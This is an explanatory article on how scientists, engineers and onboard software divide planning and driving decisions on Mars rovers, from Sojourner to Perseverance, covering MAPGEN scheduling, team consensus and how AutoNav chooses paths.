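# How scientists, engineers and autonomous rovers share planning and decisions on Mars missions

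## Why Mars rovers need both people on Earth and decisions on board

A Mars rover is a wheeled robot that carries cameras and scientific instruments across the Martian surface. People on Earth and software on the rover run it together. Scientists and engineers normally send one batch of commands for each sol, a Martian day of about 24 hours and 40 minutes, and the rover then works alone until the next batch arrives. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in California has operated five of them:

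- Sojourner landed in July 1997 and drove 104 metres in 83 sols.
- Spirit landed in January 2004 and sent its last signal in March 2010.
- Opportunity, Spirit's twin, landed three weeks after it and worked until a dust storm cut off its solar power in June 2018.
- Curiosity landed in August 2012 and is still at work: Free (2026), in *Curiosity Blog, Sols 5056-5062*, was reporting on it in November 2026.
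- Perseverance landed in February 2021 and on 11 October 2026 passed Opportunity's total, which NASA (2026) announced as the record for driving on another world.

### Distance, data, power and computing

Radio signals take about 3 minutes to travel between Mars and Earth when the planets are closest and about 22 minutes when they are farthest apart, according to NASA's *Mars Relay Network*. This delay alone rules out steering a rover live from Earth. *Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026) puts Perseverance's average speed under AutoNav, its onboard navigation software, at about 93 metres an hour. If someone on Earth tried to steer it live with Mars at its farthest, the picture on the screen would be 22 minutes old and the correction would take another 22 minutes to arrive. By then the rover would be nearly 70 metres beyond where it took the picture. With Mars at its closest,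 the rover would still travel about 9 metres before the correction arrived, far enough to hit a rock.

Driving a rover by moving it a little, stopping it and waiting for a new picture would be slow because contact with Earth is limited. Mars's rotation leaves a rover with no line of sight to Earth for about 12 hours of each day, and the direct radio link is very slow. JPL gave Curiosity's direct rate to Earth as 500 to 32,000 bits per second, so a picture compressed to one megabit would take between half a minute and more than half an hour to send. The rovers therefore send their science data to spacecraft orbiting Mars, at up to two million bits per second, and the orbiters relay it to Earth. An orbiter stays within reach for only about eight minutes at a time, long enough to receive some 100 to 250 megabits. Three orbiters have done the regular relay work since a fourth, MAVEN, went silent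 in December 2025. From February to May 2026 they returned a combined total of about 3,200 megabits a day, or roughly 400 megabytes, for two rovers. Data therefore reaches Earth in a few batches a day, at times that depend on the orbiters' paths.

Nearly all of a sol's commands reached Spirit and Opportunity before they woke up in the morning. *The Cyborg Astrobiologist* remarked in the early days of those rovers that people outside the field often imagine a time-delayed joystick instead. Power is another limit, because driving, heating, computing and transmitting all draw on the same battery. Spirit and Opportunity slept at night to save power and charged their batteries from solar panels. Curiosity and Perseverance carry small nuclear generators, which keep working when dust blocks sunlight but recharge a battery slowly.

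Perseverance's main processors are RAD750s, which are hardened against radiation but much slower as a result. The rover also carries a commercial Snapdragon chip, originally for its radio link with the Ingenuity helicopter, and Maimone and colleagues report that this chip runs more than 20 times faster. But the Snapdragon's memory is not hardened, and by 2025 the team had found at least 46 memory cells that flipped from 1 to 0 within seconds, which shows why the main processors are not commercial parts.

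The communication delay and limited data link are reasons to let the rover make decisions, but its slow computer and the consequences of a mistake are reasons to leave them to people on Earth. People are also still much better at getting a rover out of trouble nobody planned for. When Opportunity sank into a sand ripple in 2005, engineers spent 39 sols on analysis and careful commanding before it came free. *Planetary Exploration 3.0* (2026) cites the episode to argue that software can handle most normal driving but not abnormal driving. One case from 2005 would be weak evidence for a claim about today's rovers, but Perseverance has since had trouble in sand too.

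### From one downlink to the next uplink

A command cycle begins when the rover finishes its afternoon's work and an orbiter relays the results to Earth in the downlink. A team then works a planning shift and sends back a batch of commands in the uplink.

*Practicing Mars 2020 rover operations, on Earth* (Johnson, 2019) describes one such shift hour by hour. It was a rehearsal for Perseverance, with a field team in a desert playing the part of the rover. At 7:07 a.m. Pasadena time, the shift received pictures from the previous sol's drive. At 8:00 about 20 people with assigned roles met, confirmed that the rover was healthy, and heard how much data it could return before the next shift. They spent the next hour on targets. The plan they had inherited called for a 360-degree panorama, but the person commanding the camera told them that it needed almost ten times the available data volume and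 four and a half hours of rover time. They settled for a smaller mosaic at lower resolution and used the time saved for an extra observation with SuperCam, an instrument that analyses rocks from a distance. They spent another 80 minutes deciding the order of events, partly to keep shadows off the targets. At a last meeting, they checked the plan's totals against the limits.

Lydia Kivrak, who recorded decisions on real Perseverance shifts, describes much the same day in NASA's *A Day in the Life of a T-DOC*. She notes that the team may not learn whether the previous sol's plan succeeded until about two hours into the work, so it starts planning based partly on what it expects and makes corrections afterwards.

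Once the plan is fixed, engineers turn its activities (single units of work, such as a drive or an observation) into sequences, lists of commands that the rover carries out in order. They check the sequences against the written flight rules, which protect the spacecraft by restricting commands. *COCPIT* (Deliz, Connell and colleagues) describes the main planning tool, which lets every team edit the same plan at once and continuously flags any constraint that the plan breaks. *Results from the First Year and a Half of Mars 2020* (Verma, Maimone and colleagues, 2023) reports that the robotics team alone contributes hundreds or thousands of commands on nearly every sol.

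The length of this planning shift affects how much the rover gets done, because Martian afternoons arrive about 40 minutes later each Earth day. Right after a landing, teams shift their working hours to match, which Jensen and Winchell (2017), in *Mastcam-Z team blog*, call unsustainable for people with families. Once the teams return to Earth hours, the downlink comes too late for the shift on several days a month. Planners then have to use data that is two days old, and they may not be able to order a drive because they don't know the rover's position well enough. A shorter shift can start later, once the data has arrived. Planning one sol took 16 hours when Curiosity landed and 8 or 9 by 2017. The goal for Perseverance was five hours, which would avoid stale data entirely if people accepted shifts anywhere between 6 a.m. and 11 p.m. Kivrak's notes were finished about six hours after planning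 began, which suggests the team missed the goal by about an hour.

### Who proposes and who can refuse

JPL's *Science Operations* describes the roles the laboratory planned for Curiosity's operations. Scientists work in theme groups, such as geology or atmosphere, and each group's lead argues for its observations. A chair guides the groups toward a consensus and decides when they cannot reach one. A long-term planner keeps the day's requests consistent with the mission's larger aims. Instrument teams write and validate the commands for their own instruments. They may modify a request that conflicts with operational limits, as long as the modified request still serves the scientists' purpose.

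Rover planners are responsible for driving and arm movements. Two or three of them work on a rover at any time, and Astronomy's *How Mars rover drivers navigate the Red Planet* (2021) reports that they may simulate a difficult manoeuvre up to 20 times before sending it. Scientists choose the destination, and Heather Justice, a rover planner, told the magazine that her team works out how to get there safely, "or even if we can do it safely". Systems engineers can similarly limit a plan to protect the rover's energy, data and general health. One operator told Chan, Argueta and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Computer Interaction Glow Up*, that if the plan uses too much power, "something has to go". Engineers can remove an activity, but what the rover should do with the time instead is largely a scientific question.

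Chan and colleagues interviewed ten operators from Curiosity and Perseverance and found that much of their work was translating between these groups. Scientists' intentions took shape through rounds of negotiation, rather than being finished before they reached the engineers. The missions created several of the coordinating jobs only months after operations began, when the need had become obvious. Ten interviews, nine of them with JPL staff, cannot measure how common this is. But they point to a difficulty for onboard software, which must be given a fixed version of the intentions that the team works out by talking.

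### Planning horizons and fault protection

In the daily shift, called tactical planning, the team turns the latest data into commands for the next sol or few sols. Strategic planning covers weeks or months and includes choosing where the rover should go and which rocks to sample. On Perseverance, it also includes modelling anything the rover has never done before, so the team can find out early what extra testing is needed. JPL separated the two kinds of planning for Spirit and Opportunity because only tactical planning has to follow the Martian clock. *Mission Operations of the Mars Exploration Rovers* gives a target turnaround of 18 hours or less for tactical planning.

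Curiosity's team added a middle layer of planning, which *Overcoming the Challenges of Solar Rover Autonomy* (2018) describes as a bridge between the scientists and the engineers who command the rover. Perseverance has a version of it. A separate group maintains a look-ahead plan for the next three to five sols, and at the end of each shift it gives the plan for the first sol or sols to the tactical team.

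The rover makes its own decisions over seconds to hours, about whatever the plans leave open. A lower layer of software, called fault protection, stops activity and puts the rover in a safe state when something goes wrong. It responds to what the rover measures on Mars, whereas flight rules restrict what people may send in the first place. While Perseverance is moving, its software checks for dozens of possible faults eight times a second, and for several more about once per metre. Rover planners set many of the limits for each drive, such as how far the body may tilt. They also give each drive a cutoff time so that later observations and relay passes can go ahead. Reaching the cutoff counts as a fault, but long autonomous drives normally end this way.

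A sand ripple that Perseverance crossed in 2022 shows how these limits work alongside human judgement. The rover had crossed the ripple without difficulty four months before it tried again on sol 548. The planners had set a 60% limit on slip, the share of wheel motion that produces no progress. The rover measured 65.5% and stopped, 20 metres into a 200-metre drive. One wheel was already at the crest, so the planners raised the limit for single measurements to 90% and tried again on sol 551. This time a different limit, on average slip over a distance, stopped the drive at 78%. The planners then used the new data to revise all the slip settings, and on sol 555 the rover crossed the ripple and drove 237 metres. According to Verma and colleagues, the planners drew on years of experience driving earlier rovers through loose ground. The software could measure slip and stop the rover, but it could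 not determine that a higher limit was safe at that spot.

### Automation, autonomy and teaming

Automation means carrying out fixed steps without a person's help, such as taking twelve pictures at twelve preset camera angles. Autonomy means choosing among possible actions according to circumstances, as AutoNav does when it picks a way around a boulder. The distinction is not sharp, since AutoNav is also a program following instructions. In practice, a rover's action can be called autonomous if the people who sent the commands could not have written down beforehand what it would do.

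Some definitions of autonomy are based on how little people are involved. The *Endurance Science Workshop 2023 Final Report* (2025), written for a proposed Moon rover, defines driving autonomy as operating with little or no human intervention. It separates this from science autonomy, in which a spacecraft analyses its own data and acts on the result. The distinction is useful because a rover can be good at one and poor at the other. But counting interventions leaves out what people contribute in advance. Even on Perseverance's autonomous drives, rover planners choose the destination and can mark zones the rover must avoid.

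A better term for this is human-machine teaming, in which people and software each make some of the decisions in a shared task and depend on each other's work.

Whether software runs on Earth or on the rover also affects how engineers check it. Perseverance's team uses detailed models and simulation on Earth to check that the robotic arm will not collide with anything. A person can question the result and rerun the check before anything moves, so the main concern is whether the model matches Mars. When software runs on the rover, nobody sees the result before the rover acts on it. Engineers have to test the software beforehand across situations they can only partly foresee, and build in checks that work without human help.

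JPL now uses the rover's Snapdragon chip to work out the rover's position by matching camera images against a map made from orbit. Because the chip is unreliable, the program runs at least twice, and the rover accepts a position only if two runs agree to within about 10 centimetres. In February 2026, the first run failed on a memory error, the next two agreed, and the rover adopted the position they gave.

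### What changed between 2004 and 2026

| Decision | Who made it in 2004 (Spirit and Opportunity) | Who makes it in 2026 (Perseverance) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Daily plan: what to do next sol | Scientists and engineers, with MAPGEN, a planning program on Earth | Scientists and engineers, with COCPIT on Earth |
| Steering: the path to the next waypoint | Mostly rover planners, with an early AutoNav on some drives | Mostly AutoNav, with rover planners on difficult ground |
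| Targets: which rocks to examine | Scientists | Scientists, with some extra targets picked on board by AEGIS |
| Schedule: when each activity runs | People on Earth, who fixed the start times | The On Board Planner, within limits set by people |
| Route: where the waypoints go | Rover planners | Rover planners, after two trial drives with AI-drawn routes in December 2025 |

A waypoint is a point on the ground that the rover drives towards before starting its next instruction. AEGIS finds rocks in images and selects among them using criteria set by scientists. It grew out of software that looked for rocks during Opportunity's long drives, according to *Adaptive sampling with PIXL on the Mars Perseverance rover* (2024). The On Board Planner is Perseverance's scheduler. For each activity, people specify details including its priority, the earliest and latest times it may start, and which other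 activities it depends on (JPL, 2025). The two AI-planned drives were a demonstration. A generative model that can interpret images laid out the route in place of human planners, according to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026).

Perseverance has driven more than 90% of its distance with AutoNav, compared with about 5% for Spirit and Opportunity, according to collectSPACE's *Perseverance Mars rover sets record for distance driven on another world* (2026). The increase is large, but under the definition in Verma, Maimone and colleagues' *Robotic Operations During Perseverance's First Extended Mission* (2025), the 90% includes stretches where the rover mapped the ground and still followed the path sent from Earth. The mode in which AutoNav can choose its own way around obstacles accounted for about 75% of the distance up to December 2025.

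## Spirit and Opportunity: agreeing on a daily plan, 2004 onwards

On any sol, Spirit and Opportunity could do only part of what their scientists wanted. From 2004, each rover's team used the planning program MAPGEN to help turn many competing requests into one plan, usually while the rover was inactive. MAPGEN was good at scheduling activities and catching conflicts between them. But it could not determine which activities were worth doing, and the teams found that a plan could satisfy every rule in the program and still not be what they wanted.

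### One plan from many requests

William Clancey, a computer scientist at NASA's Ames Research Center, watched the teams at work in 2004. His *Mars Exploration Rover (MER)* (2009) describes Opportunity's 25th sol, on a bright February afternoon in Pasadena. Thirty-seven scientists sat in a room at JPL with black shades over the windows. They had split into four theme groups, including one for soils, and a fifth group for long-term planning.

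The day began with short talks on the new data. According to *Requesting Distant Robotic Action* (Wales, Shalin and Bass, 2007), the scientists then roughed out a plan, and each theme group took on some observations to work out in detail. An observation was a set of activities with one purpose, such as photographing the Sun at several times of day to track dust in the air. Later the theme groups' representatives met the engineers in the Science Operations Working Group, which asked each group what it wanted and settled on one plan.

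Clancey reports that every debate had to end in consensus. The chair tried to make the debates about evidence. On sol 25, the chair warned the scientists against grinding into rocks out of curiosity and said that anyone who wanted to use the grinding tool should name the hypothesis it would test. Clancey notes that in practice many observations at a new site simply recorded what was there.

Some disagreements lasted for years. Geologists tended to want to drive on and survey the land, while chemists wanted to stop and analyse. "And they want to stop at every god-damn rock!" Michael Carr, a veteran of earlier Mars missions, told Clancey. When Spirit set out for hills 1.5 miles away, nobody knew whether it would last the trip. Driving fast gave it the best chance of arriving, but would yield little data if it failed on the way. The team compromised by driving on and repeating a fixed set of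 key observations every fourth sol.

People sometimes joined a consensus without changing their minds. The team later argued over which way Spirit should go around Home Plate, a small rock formation. James Rice, a geologist, wanted to go counter-clockwise and called the dispute probably the most wrenching discussion of Spirit's mission. The rover went clockwise, mainly because winter was coming and the team feared losing solar power in the shadows. Rice said of the safety argument that one "really can't argue".

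### Living on Mars time

For the first 90 sols of each mission, the teams lived on Mars time, with shifts that followed the Martian day. According to *Choosing Mars-Time* (Bass, Wales and Shalin, 2004), they did this because a solar-powered rover was a "dying asset", expected to last about three months, so a sol without new commands was a serious loss. JPL scored the staffing options out of 1,000 points, with 400 for achieving the full mission and 100 for staff morale. Mars time did better on commanding the rover every sol and responding to problems, but worse on sustainability. Bass, Wales and Shalin judged that people could keep it up for at most about 30 sols without a break.

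Scientists who had moved to Pasadena for the mission generally coped better with the schedule than local staff, who had families to see and other JPL meetings to attend. One operator rented an apartment near the laboratory and went home only on days off. Another team member was hurt walking into a wall after a run of shifts, and a third reported falling asleep at a freeway on-ramp. Bass and colleagues, who worked the schedule themselves, knew of no lasting injuries and noted that other night work has similar effects.

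NASA also measured how the staff slept. DeRoshia, Colletti and Mallis (2008), in *The Effects of the Mars Exploration Rovers (MER) Work Schedule Regime*, recruited 30 volunteers from about 250 mission staff. The volunteers wore motion recorders on their wrists, most of them from about two weeks before the landings, and kept sleep logs when they had time. The 22 people whose sleep the researchers analysed worked longer shifts and slept less during rover operations. The researchers studied nine people's daily rhythms more closely and found a pronounced 12-hour cycle alongside the normal 24-hour one. Because the long shifts and the moving clock coincided, the study can't show how much of the lost sleep each caused.

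After the first 90 sols the teams went back to Earth time, which limited what the rovers could do. Barrett, Bass and colleagues (2009) report in *A Retrospective Snapshot of the Planning Processes in MER Operations* that a rover could then drive and move its arm only once per planning shift, even when the shift covered three sols. At first Opportunity's scientists put off decisions, hoping to see the latest data, but they soon had to write more generic plans before it arrived. Curiosity's managers set a three-month limit on Mars time from the start. According to Scientific American's *Step into the Twilight Zone*, the staff voted no when managers asked to extend it.

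Bass and colleagues argue that much of the need for Mars time came from slow planning and from staff who each knew only one job. The full planning process took 19 hours at first and about 8 by the time the teams returned to Earth time.

### How MAPGEN built a schedule

MAPGEN combined two older programs. APGEN, JPL's plan editor, could display a plan and simulate its use of power and other resources, but could not repair any problems it found. EUROPA, from NASA Ames, could work out which times the constraints allowed. Bresina, Jónsson and colleagues, in *Mixed-Initiative Planning in MAPGEN*, who helped to build the combined system, describe how it worked:

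1. The scientists' requests went in with their priorities. Scientists deliberately asked for more than would fit, so that the final plan would use all the rover's resources.
2. People added the day's constraints, such as a rule that three images of the atmosphere must be between 30 minutes and six hours apart. Flight rules were already in the program, including one against moving the arm during a drive.
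3. The program expanded each activity into its parts, added supporting activities and checked whether the constraints contradicted each other.
4. It chose an order for activities that could not overlap and looked for a place for each request. When a request took more effort to place than its priority justified, the program left it out.
5. A person, the Tactical Activity Planner, inspected the schedule and the simulated power use, then moved, shortened or removed activities. The software adjusted the other activities to keep the plan legal.

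The check in step 3 treats most constraints as limits on the gap between two times. Suppose image B must be taken at least 30 minutes after image A, and image C at least 30 minutes after B, but C must also be taken within 50 minutes of A. The first two limits put C at least 60 minutes after A, so no schedule can satisfy all three. A computer can find contradictions like this quickly, even in a large plan.

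The rule about the arm and the wheels is harder to handle, because either one may move first. Ten pairs of activities under the same kind of rule would allow up to 1,024 combinations of orders. The program had to search among them, and to produce an answer quickly it used a method that did not guarantee the best plan. Once it had picked an order, each activity still had a range of permitted start times. The screen showed one of the many schedules these ranges allowed, and the planner could move to another without restarting the search.

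Planners could choose how much of the scheduling MAPGEN did. "Plan all" built the whole schedule automatically. It fitted in nearly as many observations as possible, but people rarely used it. The planner had to explain the schedule to scientists and engineers at an approval meeting, and one built all at once was hard to explain. "Plan all" also tended to ignore preferences that nobody had been able to encode. Planners instead selected a few requests at a time, had MAPGEN fit them in, and checked the result before adding more. They could also place one activity at roughly the time they wanted and have MAPGEN move it to the nearest time the constraints allowed.

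The finished schedules were often similar to those from "plan all", but the planner had followed how they were built and always had a complete plan ready if time ran out.

### Changing a plan without rearranging it

People also wanted the rest of an agreed plan to stay the same when they changed one part of it. In a hypothetical plan, four activities must all finish by 15:00. The rover has to take close-ups of a rock before it drives away, and the panorama is meant to show the view after the drive. Someone then notices that the rock will be in shadow until 10:50.

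| Activity | Length | Agreed start | Smallest change | Another legal plan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sky image | 30 min | 10:00 | 10:00 | 13:50 |
| Close-ups of the rock | 60 min | 10:30 | 10:50 | 10:50 |
| Drive | 90 min | 11:30 | 11:50 | 11:50 |
| Panorama | 30 min | 13:00 | 13:20 | 13:20 |

Both new plans obey every constraint, but the last one moves the sky image by almost four hours. If the atmosphere group had wanted to compare that image with one taken at 10:00 the sol before, and nobody had entered this as a constraint, the image would be useless to them. Someone would have to spot the problem under time pressure, in a plan with far more than four activities.

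MAPGEN dealt with this by recording when people had last scheduled each activity. When something had to change, it chose permitted times as close as possible to the recorded ones. In the example, a planner could drag the close-ups to 10:50, and the software would delay the drive and the panorama by 20 minutes without moving the sky image. It would not let the close-ups start after 12:00, because the panorama would then run past 15:00. The recorded times did not have to be permitted ones, so planners could also sketch a rough plan and have the software turn it into a workable one.

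When MAPGEN rejected a change, planners often could not find out why. The program could list a minimal set of conflicting constraints, as in the example of the three images. In a real plan this list might contain hundreds of constraints, and only the developers used it, to find bugs. Bresina and colleagues call the need for better explanations their clearest lesson. Their method for shortening the lists typically made them ten times shorter, but that could still leave dozens of constraints for a planner with a deadline.

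Scientists also had no proper way to express a preference in the program. They could require a spectrometer reading between 10:00 and 15:00, but could not add that noon would be best. Planners could get closer to noon by repeatedly tightening the limits, but this took too long.

Finally, MAPGEN never let a plan break a rule, even briefly while someone was working on it. Planners sometimes wanted to break one temporarily, and Barrett and colleagues add that JPL occasionally waived flight rules. If a rover was already in danger, for example, a normally forbidden action might be the safest one. A program that always enforces every rule is less useful in such a case, although JPL would still want safeguards around any exception.

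### Names that kept a request's meaning

Scientists first had to get their requests to the engineers without losing the purpose behind them. The commands did not help, because they described the rover's internal state and could not refer to a rock. Wales and colleagues studied this problem for three and a half years using methods from anthropology. They sat in on tests and meetings, took notes and video, and analysed what scientists typed into their planning software. After each test they recommended changes, then watched what the team did with them.

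In a 2001 field test with a rover on Earth, researchers found that scientists were using the same name for a rock and for the work to be done on it. This caused little trouble in conversation, since people said which instrument they meant. But names in the software did not include the instrument, so anyone looking up earlier work on the same rock could easily be confused. For the 2002 test, the researchers recommended names built from the instrument, the feature and the exact target. For example, Pancam_Shoe_Heel meant pointing the panoramic camera at a spot called Heel on a feature called Shoe.

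By the time the rovers landed, names could also include the method and the timing. Post-MB_MI_5position_ElCapitan was a request for five microscope pictures of a rock called El Capitan, to be taken after the Mössbauer spectrometer had finished with it. Planners using MAPGEN could tell from the name that the order mattered, and so could the specialists who turned the request into commands, though engineers would have preferred plain numbers. The specialists had a lot to fill in, since a template for a single microscope picture had 47 parameters.

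The scientists kept the naming system during the mission but adapted it. Names grew longer as the team found more timing conditions to include. Engineers who reused old plans as templates asked for the timing to come first, so Pancam_Tau_Anytime (Tau stands for a measurement of atmospheric dust) became Anytime_Pancam Tau.

The researchers could not impose their system, so its survival is some evidence that it was useful. They were insiders, though, as Bass became deputy chief of the science team. They did not compare error rates with and without the new names, so nobody knows how many mistakes the names prevented.

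### Learning to see as the rover sees

After his observations, Clancey interviewed six of the scientists, and he later wrote a book about the mission, *Working on Mars*. His interviewees talked about the rover almost as if it were their own body. Nathalie Cabrol, a planetary geologist, had seen colleagues turn their heads as they asked for a picture "behind us". David Des Marais recalled that the scientists first used engineering diagrams to work out what the rover could reach, but later needed them less because they had gained a sense of its body.

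Clancey thinks this feeling also helped the scientists work as a group, because everyone could feel that they were exploring through the rover even though no one could take individual credit for the mission's discoveries. This explanation is his interpretation, based on only six interviews. He also notes that the mission's daily reports described only what the rover did, although it was carrying out the scientists' decisions.

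Janet Vertesi, a sociologist now at Princeton, studied the same mission for longer. New Books Network's introduction to her 2015 book, *Seeing Like a Rover*, dates her fieldwork to 2006–2008. The title comes from a team member, quoted in Mazzotti's review, who said "you kind of learn to see like a Rover". Vertesi treats this as a skill that people learn from each other. In her 2012 article of the same name, she examines how the team used images and bodily gestures to decide where to drive, and argues that these habits also helped to keep order within the team. According to the Chicago Distribution Center's summary, the book also shows team members negotiating over which pictures to take and then using the processed images to reach consensus.

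In *My first day roving on Mars*, the planner wkiri describes a shift in August 2013 when Opportunity had to pass over a rock to reach its target. The rock was small by human standards, but the rover's arm hung down slightly even when folded for driving. The drive engineers rotated a 3D simulation on the screen so that everyone could see the rock from all sides. A scientist on the phone asked whether the rover could just lift its arm, but the lead planner said this was too risky. They decided to stop at the rock and take more pictures. The simulation helped people in several places see the same problem, as Vertesi's argument would suggest, but an engineer with authority over the drive had to settle the matter.

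### Does the organisation or the hardware shape the mission?

Vertesi also argues that the way a team is organised affects what its spacecraft does. *Sociological Considerations for the Success of Planetary Exploration Missions*, a paper by Vertesi, Pappalardo and colleagues written to advise on US planetary science for 2013–2022, contrasts Spirit and Opportunity with larger missions. The two rovers had a single lead scientist, and their team shared all the instruments and data. The paper links this arrangement to observations that combined several instruments and to people's loyalty to the whole team. On many larger missions, each instrument has its own lead scientist and the instrument teams compete for the spacecraft's time.

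Their most detailed example is Cassini, which orbited Saturn. NASA chose its instruments and teams in 1989, when the design included movable platforms that would let instruments point in different directions. Budget cuts removed the platforms in 1992 and left the instruments fixed to the spacecraft's body. The teams had expected to work independently, but now one team could not point its instrument without turning everyone else's. Team members said this made planning slower and more expensive.

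This example is at least as good an argument that hardware matters. Voyager's teams had used a movable platform very efficiently with the same kind of organisation. Cassini's teams kept that organisation while the spacecraft changed, and the mismatch caused the trouble.

The rovers' hardware and goals also made cooperation easier. Their instruments could all examine the same rock, and their main goal was to find evidence of past water, whereas Cassini's team had Saturn, its rings and dozens of moons to study. Rover scientists could give way more easily in meetings because they could often ask again the next day. According to The Space Review's discussion of Vertesi's book, a rover team can often repeat a failed measurement, but a spacecraft flying past a moon may get only one chance.

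There is also some reason to be cautious about the evidence. According to a summary of Vertesi's later research project, published by Grantome, rover team members consistently described their own mission as uniquely harmonious. The summary raises the question of whether it was. Team members who are proud of their team may not be the best judges of why it works. The paper for NASA also argued for involving more social scientists in missions, and was written partly by people who had worked on the rovers.

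A better test would compare two similar rovers run by differently organised teams. Curiosity is a closer comparison than Cassini because it is a rover whose instruments have separate lead scientists, but it had not yet landed when Vertesi and her colleagues wrote their paper. Their examples make it plausible that organisation affects how easily scientists combine their instruments and how much planning costs, but are weaker evidence that it determines where a rover goes. At Home Plate, for example, a team known for its consensus chose its route largely because of the rover's solar panels.

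### How people and software divided the work

By 2009 planning was much faster, though MAPGEN was only part of the reason. Barrett and colleagues report that scheduling one sol's activities took up to four hours at first, but five years later scheduling as many as three sols often took less than 45 minutes. They attribute much of the improvement to a simple spreadsheet that staff prepared the day before. It showed when the rover would be awake, when it could communicate and how much energy it would have, so the scientists knew roughly how much they could ask for before they began. Staff could build the spreadsheet only after months of experience had shown them which patterns recurred.

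Because the requests nearly fitted from the start, people using MAPGEN usually just inspected the plan and made small changes. They shortened or removed observations when power ran low, and the software moved the rest. Large changes remained awkward. Scientists seldom asked to move an observation to another sol because doing so could violate many of the constraints that made small changes easy. People also added commands that MAPGEN did not model, including new routines as the rovers aged.

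Much of the work in the August 2013 shift still consisted of going back and forth over the plan. The scientists chose the easier to reach of two rocks. The planners' tools then showed that driving only a couple of metres would drain the battery too far, because long observations had left it at 80% charge. The planners added a morning nap so the rover could recharge in the sun, and after several more attempts the plan cleared the limit by 0.1 amp-hours. At the end, people checked their own parts of the plan and called out "check!" The shift ran about two hours late.

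The software had shown it could propose a workable schedule and catch conflicts that people might miss. Scientists still decided what the rover should investigate, and planners had to be able to defend the schedule as their own. Hazelrig, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *Mars 2020 Simple Planner*, report that the teams used MAPGEN for most of the mission. A 2007 proposal to put a scheduler on the rover was not approved, so scheduling stayed on Earth.

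## Steering: from short cautious drives to the distance record, 1997 to 2026

Unlike scheduling, steering had been partly automatic since 1997. Sojourner could avoid obstacles, but according to Digital Trends it had to stop every 13 centimetres while its computer worked out the next move. By 2026 Perseverance could map the ground and choose a path almost without slowing down, and its planners used this ability for most of its driving. It was still mostly people who judged whether the ground would support the rover, and they sometimes got it wrong.

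### Three ways to drive

In a directed drive, rover planners study 3D images of the ground near the rover and lay out an exact path. The rover follows it, measuring distance by how far its wheels have turned. This is fast, and it works well on firm ground that the planners can see clearly. On loose sand, though, the wheels can turn without moving the rover far.

Visual odometry measures this slip from images. The rover photographs the ground with two cameras, drives about a metre, takes another pair of pictures and finds the same features in both pairs. It calculates how far it moved, and in which direction, from the change in their positions. If the wheels turned far enough to cover one metre but the rover moved only 40 centimetres, the slip was 60%. People still set the path, but the rover can correct its estimate of its position and stop if it slips too much.

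The method needs visible features to match. It has worked in 99.83% of attempts on Perseverance, according to Maimone and colleagues. In late 2024, however, the rover came to a 75-metre stretch so bland that the software failed 34 times. The failures cut two drives short. For the third, planners switched off the protection against such failures and required only one successful measurement every 20 metres. They knew from the rover's mechanical specifications that it could still free itself after turning its wheels for 20 metres without moving forward, and the ground had proved firm. The failures continued for 26 metres, until the rover reached ground with more texture.

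The third way to drive is with AutoNav. The rover maps the ground ahead and chooses its own path to the next waypoint, so it can drive beyond the area that people could inspect.

On the older rovers, planners paid for these abilities in driving time. Spirit, Opportunity and Curiosity had to stop, take pictures, process them and choose a short move, then stop again after making it. On Spirit and Opportunity, visual odometry alone took more than a minute per step. McHenry, Abcouwer and colleagues (2020), in *Mars 2020 Autonomous Rover Navigation*, give Curiosity's average speeds, shown here beside Perseverance's:

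| Rover and way of driving | Average speed | Time to drive 100 m |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Curiosity, directed | 103 m/h | 58 min |
| Curiosity, directed with visual odometry | 46 m/h | 2 h 10 min |
| Curiosity, AutoNav without visual odometry | 15.7 m/h | 6 h 22 min |
| Curiosity, AutoNav with visual odometry | 11.3 m/h | 8 h 51 min |
| Perseverance, AutoNav with visual odometry | 93 m/h | 1 h 5 min |

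A rover can drive for only a few hours a day. *Perseverance Rapid Traverse Campaign* (Rankin, Del Sesto et al., 2023) reports that Perseverance's planners never had more than four and a quarter hours of driving time in a sol, even during a month devoted to covering ground. In that time, Curiosity would travel less than 50 metres with both AutoNav and visual odometry running, so its planners had good reason to use AutoNav sparingly even if they trusted it completely.

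### How AutoNav picks a path

Perseverance's AutoNav repeats the same cycle about once per metre. Abcouwer, Daftry and colleagues (2020), in *Machine Learning Based Path Planning for Improved Rover Navigation*, describe its steps:

1. Two cameras take a pair of images. The software measures how far each point shifts between the left and right image. Nearby points shift more, so this gives their distance.
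2. The software adds the points to a height map, a grid centred on the rover that holds the average height of the ground in each cell.
3. From the height map it makes a coarser map of how costly each area would be to cross, based on tilt, roughness and driving time. Ground that is too steep, or that planners have marked as forbidden, gets an infinite cost. Ground that the cameras have not yet covered costs more than ground known to be flat.
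4. It lists candidate paths. The rover cannot steer while it is rolling, so each path consists of a turn on the spot followed by two curves of three metres each. In the standard set-up for the team's simulations there were 14 turns to choose from (including no turn) and 11 shapes for each curve, which makes 14 × 11 × 11 = 1,694 paths.
5. It ranks the paths by cost. The cost includes the time spent turning, the ground along the path, and an estimate for the rest of the way to the waypoint.
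6. Starting with the cheapest path, it checks at regular intervals whether the wheels and body would clear the ground. It rejects a path that breaks a limit and adds to the cost of one that comes close. Once it has done a set amount of checking, it takes the cheapest path that has passed.
7. The rover drives only the first metre of that path, or makes the first 30 degrees of the turn, and the cycle starts again with new images.

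The clearance check takes up most of the computing time. Checking every path at 25-centimetre intervals would take more than 22,000 evaluations and over three minutes of computing, so the software picks a good path instead of searching for the best one.

Suppose path A ranks first with a cost of 10, B second with 12 and C third with 13. A would scrape a rock, so it fails. B passes, but it comes so close to the tilt limit that the check adds 6, raising its cost to 18. C passes easily, with a final cost of 14. AutoNav takes C if it gets that far down the list. If it reaches its checking limit after B, it takes B, which is safe but worse. *MLNav* (2022) points out this weakness and adds that the software may have to check the whole list if the only safe path is at the bottom.

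The older rovers used a simpler check that treated the rover as a disc large enough to cover it at any angle. Their software therefore could not plan a route through a gap wide enough only for a rover going straight, or over a rock that would pass between the wheels. McHenry and colleagues found that this left almost no chance of finding a 100-metre path where rocks covered 15% of the ground.

For each wheel, Perseverance's check finds the highest and lowest ground that the wheel might rest on. It then calculates the worst possible tilt and the smallest possible gap under the body. As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose the body rides 60 centimetres above the bottom of the wheels, and the ground under them may dip by 3 centimetres. A 35-centimetre rock between the wheels would then leave a gap of at least 22 centimetres. If the required gap is 25 centimetres, the path fails,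 even if the wheels would probably miss the dip.

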